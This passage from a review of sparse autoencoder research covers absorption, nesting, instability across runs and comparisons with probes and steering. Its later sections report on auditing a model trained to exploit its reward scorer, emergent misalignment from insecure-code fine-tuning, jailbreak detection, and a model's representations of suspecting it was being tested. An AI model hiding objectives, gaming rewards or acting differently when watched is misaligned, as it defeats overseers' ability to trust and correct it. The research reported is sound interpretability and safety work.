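|---|---|---|
| Active latents on "snake" | 1 | 1 |
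| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of coefficients on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbed version is sparser by either measure, as long as the *s* latent turns off on "short". Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with this structure, where the general feature was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%. Absorption lowers the average number of active latents for these two features from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE learned the absorbed version. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly.

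In Gemma 2 2B, the "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S". (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1.) That was about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, ablating it had almost no effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the "short" latent.

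Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption. It counts a token only if all the main latents for its letter are off and a single other latent clearly carries the information, so it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or the information is spread across several other latents.

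First letters matter little, but the same thing could happen with any general feature that has common special cases. For example, a latent for deception could fail to fire on the kinds of deception that have their own latents. Reading the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

### Composition and hedging

Composition merges independent features. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue" and "square" are the model's actual features.

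Hedging, by contrast, affects dictionaries that are too small. If a dictionary has room for only one latent where the model has two correlated features, the latent's direction becomes a mixture of both. Suppose one latent covers all words starting with S, and a fifth of them are "short". With the direction *s*, the squared error is 0 for other words and 1 for "short", an average of 0.20. With the direction 0.97*s* + 0.23*h*, the error is 0.05 for other words and 0.55 for "short", an average of 0.15. The mixture has a lower squared error even without a sparsity penalty, so weakening the penalty would not prevent it.

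Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found similar mixtures in real dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They described the latents of small dictionaries as combinations of latents from a dictionary of 131,072 latents. In a dictionary of 512, a latent for words starting with "a" was 0.91 times the large dictionary's "a" direction, plus small amounts of "as", "ab" and others. In a dictionary of 4,096, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* film franchise, each of which had its own latent in the large dictionary.

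### Nested dictionaries

Larger dictionaries encourage absorption and smaller ones encourage hedging, so changing the size only trades one defect for another. Bussmann and colleagues instead train dictionaries of several sizes inside one another and call the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls. Theirs has 65,536 latents, and the loss adds up the errors of five reconstructions:

loss = |x − x̂(2,048)|² + |x − x̂(6,144)|² + |x − x̂(14,336)|² + |x − x̂(30,720)|² + |x − x̂(65,536)|²

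Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only. Another term revives dead latents, and BatchTopK keeps the coefficients sparse.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes much later. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of *s + h*, and its squared error is 2. If the S latent fires, only *h* is missing and the error is 1. Absorption now increases the error of every dictionary that lacks the "short" latent.

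Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The Matryoshka SAE was also better at isolating single concepts, and its latents scored about as highly on automated interpretation as the ordinary SAE's. For most purposes, this seems worth the loss of two percentage points of explained variance. However, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, so they are under the same pressure to hedge as the latents of any small dictionary.

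Changing the training text can reduce absorption further. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." while collecting activations, to break up words that usually occur together. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, this raised a Matryoshka SAE's score on Gemma 2 2B from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents. With 80 active latents, the score fell from 99.0 to 97.3, so masking seems useful mainly for very sparse dictionaries.

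Nesting does not ensure that another training run finds the same latents. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a reusable core by training repeatedly and keeping the latents with the largest estimated effect on the model's loss. After seven rounds, the core contained 197 of about 65,000 latents. Each round started with the previous core's encoder vectors, so these latents proved useful repeatedly, but independent runs might not have found them.

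### Two runs, different latents

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a seed number. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize average similarity, doing this separately for encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows directions up to 46 degrees apart.

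Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained in separate runs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Many of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.87, but its closest match in another run was unrelated. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some meaningful latents.

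Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

Two runs may learn different latents that still span the same part of activation space. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, so two runs could recover the same plane without sharing an axis. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The subspace these unstable latents spanned in one run closely matched the subspace from another.

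Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect using artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always found the 80, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents were less concentrated. By one measure, they spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. A good match between runs is therefore less surprising than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some instability may have other causes.

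Unstable latents are also less important. They fire less often and tend to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Instability is therefore less of a concern for someone who uses an SAE as a whole than for someone who wants to study one particular latent.

### More data and crowded neighbours

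Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstructions were already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, but most latents did not match. On Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Good reconstructions therefore don't show that an SAE has found reproducible latents. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

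More data seems unlikely to remove the instability altogether. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

In November 2026, Lim, Dasari and colleagues showed in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* how to predict which latents would reappear in a second SAE without having to train one. For each latent, they calculated the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with close neighbours reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be the stable ones because every run would have to find them.

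On Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent had closer neighbours than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. How often a latent fires predicted stability much less well, at 61%. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. This suggests that the matches were not accidents caused by crowded regions offering more latents to match.

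With 64 active latents, 64% of latents reappeared in both of the other runs, but with 256 active, only 3.4% did. Pythia-70M's activations have just 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and most latents in that dictionary rarely or never fired. Lim and colleagues tested only small models, the largest with 410 million parameters.

### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of latents that cannot be broken down further. The results on seeds count against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties.

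Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and the same pattern continued in larger SAEs.

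To test whether latents break down further, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a first SAE's latents. The meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 original latents as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time.

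The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so "Einstein" may contain more than "scientist", "German" and "famous". Still, the experiment shows that many latents in a large dictionary overlap heavily with simpler ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Features that are not single directions

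Some properties may not correspond to single directions at all. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week, and the months of the year, as points on a circle. Numbering the days from 0 to 6, day *i* would be at

(cos(2πi/7), sin(2πi/7))

When the days of the week are arranged in a circle, Monday is next to Sunday, and moving forward three days is always the same rotation. Neither of the circle's two coordinates means much without the other, so the natural unit is the circle rather than a single direction.

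An SAE can still reconstruct the circle exactly. It can use seven latents, one per day, of which only one has to be active at a time, or four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of each axis, of which up to two are active. Each latent in the seven-latent dictionary has a clear name, but the coefficients do not show that the days form a cycle. A researcher has to compare the latents' directions to notice that. Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of GPT-2 latents that traces out such a cycle on the names of weekdays.

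If several sets of latents describe a circle equally well, training runs with different seeds may learn different ones. Bhalla and colleagues make this argument for curved sets in general in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, concepts with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents, so we should expect runs to learn different sets.

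Peng and colleagues reply that single directions could still be the basic units of a curved set. If several ordinary features vary in strength together, the activations can trace a curve even when the features' directions are unrelated. They found small groups of latents that reproduce the curved arrangement of dates and of colour codes. This shows that describing the activations as a curve is compatible with describing them as a combination of single directions, but it doesn't show which description matches how a model computes with dates.

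### Massive activations

A language model's activations often include a few extremely large values, mainly at the first token. These massive activations attract attention to positions that carry little information. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that massive activations can concentrate up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations along one direction, *v*, which distorts two standard measurements.

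One is explained variance. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but only about 0.11% lay outside the one large direction, *v*, and the SAE failed to explain a third of that.

The other is a latent's importance, measured by how much the model's loss rises when the latent is removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

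An SAE can build a direction *v* in many ways. Suppose it has to produce 10*v*, and *u* is a perpendicular direction. One latent pointing along *v* would need a coefficient of 10. Two latents with directions 0.6*v* + 0.8*u* and 0.6*v* − 0.8*u*, each with a coefficient of 8.33, give the same result because the *u* parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution, so the result varies between runs. In the second solution, removing one latent leaves 5*v* and an unwanted 6.67 of *u*, which makes the latent look very important.

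An L1 penalty does favor the first solution, because its coefficients add up to 10, compared with 16.7 for the second. Adding a small penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no effect on reconstruction. Delisle and Tan also tried subtracting the *v* component before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match.

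This qualifies the finding that stable latents matter most. Across a whole dictionary, important latents are slightly more likely to reappear, but in affected models the top of the importance ranking is full of arbitrary ones. Researchers who build circuits usually start from the top, so they should check for this problem. Gemma 2 models do not have it. The problem also does not explain most of the disagreement between seeds, because the share of matching latents in the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68% after the correction.

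### The theory of atomic features

The most developed defence of SAEs is the theory that Peng and colleagues published in October 2026. They assume that a model has a fixed set of *M* atomic features, and that every activation is a sum of at most *K* of them:

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Each *aᵢ* is a direction, and each *zᵢ* is a strength of zero or more. The directions must differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from the activation.

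They first proved that any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents. They illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would need to add a second word, "nosidewalk". With the ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk", one word would be enough.

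The proof requires all combinations of features to occur, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes do not meet this requirement, because each colour or shape is either present or absent. Nine combined latents can therefore describe them exactly, with one active at a time. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce them.

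Real dictionaries are too small to include every feature, and this is where the recovery principle applies. It guarantees that a dictionary with *m* latents will recover feature *i* if

pᵢ ≥ C · (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M)

Here *pᵢ* is how often feature *i* is active, *C* is a constant, and the sum is over all features except the *m* most common. So the most common features get their own latents first, and a larger dictionary keeps them and adds rarer ones. A similar guarantee holds for parent and child features, such as "starts with S" and "short".

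The theorem guarantees recovery of relatively few features. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary size *m*, so quadrupling *m* only doubles it. Simulated SAEs recovered far more. The theorem also assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the best possible loss, which an SAE's one-step encoder may not achieve. Even so, it covers more realistic cases than *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which proved full recovery only when activations almost never contain two features at once.

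Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- **Many latents in a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones.** About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries.
- **SAEs trained on different data should share latents.** Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59%. Principal components, which depend heavily on the data, shared at most 15% and usually about 1%.
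- **Large enough dictionaries should contain both parents and children.** For word prefixes, places and species, the largest two dictionaries were best at every level of the hierarchy.

The third prediction implies that a latent lost to splitting will return as the dictionary grows, and in some cases it did. The latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 latents, 24% in one of 2,048 and 95% in one of 131,072. But Peng and colleagues had also allowed more active latents in the larger dictionaries. When they allowed the same number in the smaller ones, the dip disappeared. This suggests that allowing too few active latents contributes more to splitting than dictionary size does.

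All these tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. The absorption studies and most of the seed studies used activations at individual tokens inside a language model. Peng and colleagues propose testing residual streams next.

The theory can explain part of the disagreement between seeds. If only the common features are guaranteed a latent, the rest of a large dictionary may well vary from run to run. A larger dictionary has more guaranteed latents, but they make up a smaller share of it, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. By the same logic, we can infer little about large dictionaries from the 70% result, because it concerns about 2,900 latents, or 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. The main experiments also varied the size and the data, and did not isolate the effect of the seed.

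Other results fit the theory less well. Peng and colleagues recommend larger dictionaries with more active latents, but Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that more active latents made TopK SAEs less stable. The theory also implies that frequent features are the reproducible ones. Stable latents in GPT-2 did fire more than twice as often as unstable ones on average. But Paulo and Belrose found many frequent latents that appeared in only one run, and in Lim and colleagues' tests, frequency predicted stability only slightly better than chance.

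## Comparison with simpler methods on practical tasks

Split and unstable latents would matter less if SAEs let people do things they could not do otherwise. Until 2025, few researchers had tested this against good alternatives. Most papers compared SAEs with other SAEs, using measures such as reconstruction error. Early in 2025, three groups compared SAEs with simpler methods for classifying text and steering models, and the results considerably lowered expectations for SAEs.

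### Probes on 113 datasets

An SAE probe reads a property from the coefficients of a few latents instead of from the whole activation. If each latent captures one concept, an SAE probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, which ought to help when training data is scarce or messy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

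Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted only to the 16 or 128 latents whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

If you try enough SAE probes, one will score well on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task before seeing its test results. They picked the one that did best on validation data, then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only ordinary classifiers to choose from and once with SAE probes added. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

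With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Harder conditions did not help the SAEs:

- **Scarce data:** with 2 to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference at any size.
- **Class imbalance:** the same was true when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** with up to half of the training labels flipped, validation data is no longer a reliable guide, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average.
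- **Distribution shift:** on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. It was closer to a detector for a pair of English words, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which responds to the bridge in many languages.

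These results seemed to conflict with a 2024 study in which Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used each latent's highest coefficient anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team switched to highest coefficients, the share of datasets on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%. Much of its apparent advantage had come from using more of the text, which does not require an SAE.

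Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They stress that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Harmful requests and Google DeepMind's decision

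Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so it had more reason than most to hope that SAEs would do well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the practical task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into complying).

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, some with jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. The test also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. They expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar prompts and SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones.

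The ordinary probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. However, it lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the ordinary probe did, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The original SAEs had never been trained on the model's own side of a conversation, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Part of the remaining gap comes from information missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Training an ordinary probe on the original SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation lowered its AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

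Smith and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts. Or it may have latents for misleading cues as well as for the real signal, so a sparse probe would be no better protected against those cues than a dense one.

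The team then decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and work on other problems, such as how fine-tuning changes a model and how to interpret models that reason before answering. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. They also considered other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and the shortage of positive results with clear comparisons. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

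The announcement is less dismissive of SAEs than its reputation suggests. Smith and colleagues gave up the hope that a little more work would make models easy to understand, but they still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and do not think everyone should stop working on them. They regard Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign, and concede that nobody can yet tell which flaws of SAEs are fundamental and which are fixable.

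### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model then judged each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

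score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any count makes the whole score zero.

AxBench also tests detection, meaning how well a method can tell whether a text contains the concept. Averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
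| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

Difference in means averages the model's activations on texts with the concept, subtracts their average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. This simple method beat the SAE at both tasks, by a wide margin at detection.

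The lowest non-zero score for an answer is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six answers steered by the SAE scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. A direction that works well for detecting a concept is evidently not always good for steering a model towards it. The linear probe's direction was among the best at detection but steered even worse than the SAE, and choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved the SAE's detection without improving its steering.

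Wu and colleagues tested integrated gradients, an input attribution method, on concept detection. They trained a classifier on the model's activations, then used each token's attribution score for the classifier's output to detect the concept. This did worse than guessing. Attribution scores were not designed to indicate whether a concept is present, so the result is weak evidence about their value for their usual purpose.

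AxBench is somewhat unfair to SAEs because its descriptions of latents come from automated interpretation, which tends to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns. If a description is wrong, the SAE gets a low score for failing to produce a concept that its latent never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the poor result. However, wrong descriptions cannot easily explain why latents chosen with labelled examples steered no better.

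### Better choices of latent

Later work focused on choosing which latents to steer with. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output. Steering hard with a latent that fired strongly on the token "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". Steering with a latent that had a strong effect on the output produced coherent text about that latent's subject. A single run of the model is enough to estimate a latent's effect on the output.

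*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that it is not best to simply pick the latents most correlated with a behaviour. Steering with other latents that pointed in a similar direction to a linear probe worked about as well, which would make sense if the SAE had split one concept among several latents.

The strongest recovery in SAE steering performance comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B using posts that users had tagged by topic on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, rather than automated descriptions. They looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, dropped those with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several of the 11 forums they used,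 the steering score came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6 for this model, though prompting was still better.

This is good evidence that poor labels had held SAEs back in AxBench. It does not show that SAEs can steer towards any concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent. AxBench's LoRA score was also a fairly low baseline. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reported 0.914 for LoRA on AxBench's 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in Wu and colleagues' results. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. For example, if steering with a latent produces the expected topic, that helps confirm the latent's label.

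### Steering the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) sets a different steering task, which is to make a model answer in a chosen language whatever language the question is in. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
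| Difference in means, on the residual stream | 84.5 |
| Neurons selected for each language | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference in means, on SAE coefficients | 42.3 |

The first and last rows use the same method, once on raw activations and once on latents, so the SAE appears to halve the score. However, the comparison is not exact because the layers differ. Raw activations did best at layer 20, while SAEs were available for only five layers, the best of which was layer 25.

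*CLaS-Bench* suggests that the gap may come from errors in the SAE's reconstruction or from training data that covers some languages poorly. Reconstruction error is a doubtful cause, because the experiment adds it back after steering. Poor language coverage fits the uneven results better. The SAE method scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, while the same method on raw activations scored 97.6 and 84.6. The choice of latent may also matter, since a 2025 study by Chou and colleagues switched the output language with up to 90% success by changing a single well-chosen latent.

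### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models by holding related latents at fixed values. According to a summary by Kantamneni and colleagues, this was less effective than existing methods.

The study shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test questions. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so a wrong answer after unlearning may only mean that it guessed differently. Farrell and colleagues therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. That left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model and 522 for the other. This precaution is sensible, but it means readers can't compare the study's percentages directly with results on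 the full set.

Later methods are more selective. Dynamic SAE Guardrails intervene only when the latents suggest that a prompt concerns the forbidden topic. CRISP uses latents to guide a permanent change to the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would have to match the knowledge removed, the tests of what the model retains and the attempts to reteach it that knowledge. Without such a comparison, an improvement might come mostly from the rule for when to intervene rather than from the dictionary.

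### Known and unknown concepts

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva, Jon Kleinberg, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg wrote *Position*, the best-known defence of SAEs. They accept nearly all of these results, but observe that in every task where SAEs lost, someone had specified the concept in advance. For example, researchers probe for whether a text mentions dogs, steer the model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or begin unlearning with a list of dangerous topics.

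There are good reasons to expect SAEs to do worse than simpler methods at probing and steering. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the activation it came from, so a probe on the activation starts with an advantage. For steering, the simpler method is prompting, and developers have already trained the model to follow instructions in prompts.

In other tasks, the goal is to find an unknown concept. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes readers click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Probes and prompts are little help here, because the researcher would have to guess the concept first. An SAE supplies a long list of candidates, and the researcher can search it for those that predict clicks or are active during the addition.

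*Position* also answers much of the criticism about unreliable latents by pointing out that researchers can test an idea without the SAE, even if a faulty latent suggested it. For example, a latent for questions might miss a third of the headlines that contain one. It would be a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to suspect that questions attract clicks. The researcher could then have people or a language model mark every headline that contains a question, and use those labels to test the idea. A faulty latent may waste some time, but the later check can catch a false conclusion.

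The argument for why the negative results are not conclusive is persuasive, but it does not show that SAEs are better at discovery than other methods. That question has to be answered separately for each use.

### Discoveries, and whether simpler methods could have made them

**Hypotheses about text.** Generating hypotheses about text is the use with the best comparisons to simpler methods. Movva and colleagues (2025) train an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, select the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe them. They compared this method with simpler ones, including asking a language model for hypotheses directly, topic models, counts of short phrases, and the same procedure without the SAE. The SAE version produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. A related study used latents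 to analyse the human preference data used to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

**Misleading cues in datasets.** While preparing their test of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues found that an SAE latent for question marks separated the two classes very well, because all the questions were in the harmless set and the harmful set contained only instructions. An ordinary probe would have learned this shortcut without anyone noticing. The team removed it before running the comparison, which helped the probe outperform the SAE.

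Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in datasets. In a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT's, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for bad grammar often conflicted with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from 25% of the labels.

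They then showed that logistic regression could have found the same problems. When they ran the human-or-AI classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Most of the sentences on which the grammar classifier disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical. These results are the most direct challenge to *Position*, since nobody had specified these cues in advance.

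The SAE retained some advantages. On the mislabelled sentences, the single grammar latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. An SAE can also separate cues that an ordinary classifier would combine into one direction. Using a public dictionary avoids most of the work, since the SAE has already been trained.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. SAEs were among the successful tools, but so were searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, so the exercise doesn't show that the audit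 needed SAEs.

**Persona latents.** Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared latents before and after such fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" latent had the most influence on the bad behaviour, and its activity could predict whether a model would be misaligned. Other researchers showed in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a difference in means also gives a direction that controls the behaviour. The simpler method is therefore enough to find and suppress the effect. The latent also helps researchers interpret it, because the texts that activate the latent suggest what kind of character the model has adopted.

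**Suspicion of being tested.** For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic used SAE latents to see what changed in the model during the later stages of training. Latents for fake or suspicious content grew stronger, and suppressing such representations made the model misbehave more in some tests. A linear probe could test for this suspicion once someone had thought of it, so here too the SAE was most useful for suggesting what to look for.

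### Why studies disagree

The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues attributes much of the disagreement over SAEs to differences between the experiments. The same latents can also help or hurt depending on the goal. The goal in CLaS-Bench is to strengthen whatever represents the output language, while the search system LangSAE removes what represents language so that a question in one language can match a document in another.

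The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones, but the ordinary classifiers used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues had shown how much a stronger baseline can change such a result. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the difference in baselines may not explain the whole disagreement between the two studies, because the studies also differed in how they chose latents and trained classifiers.

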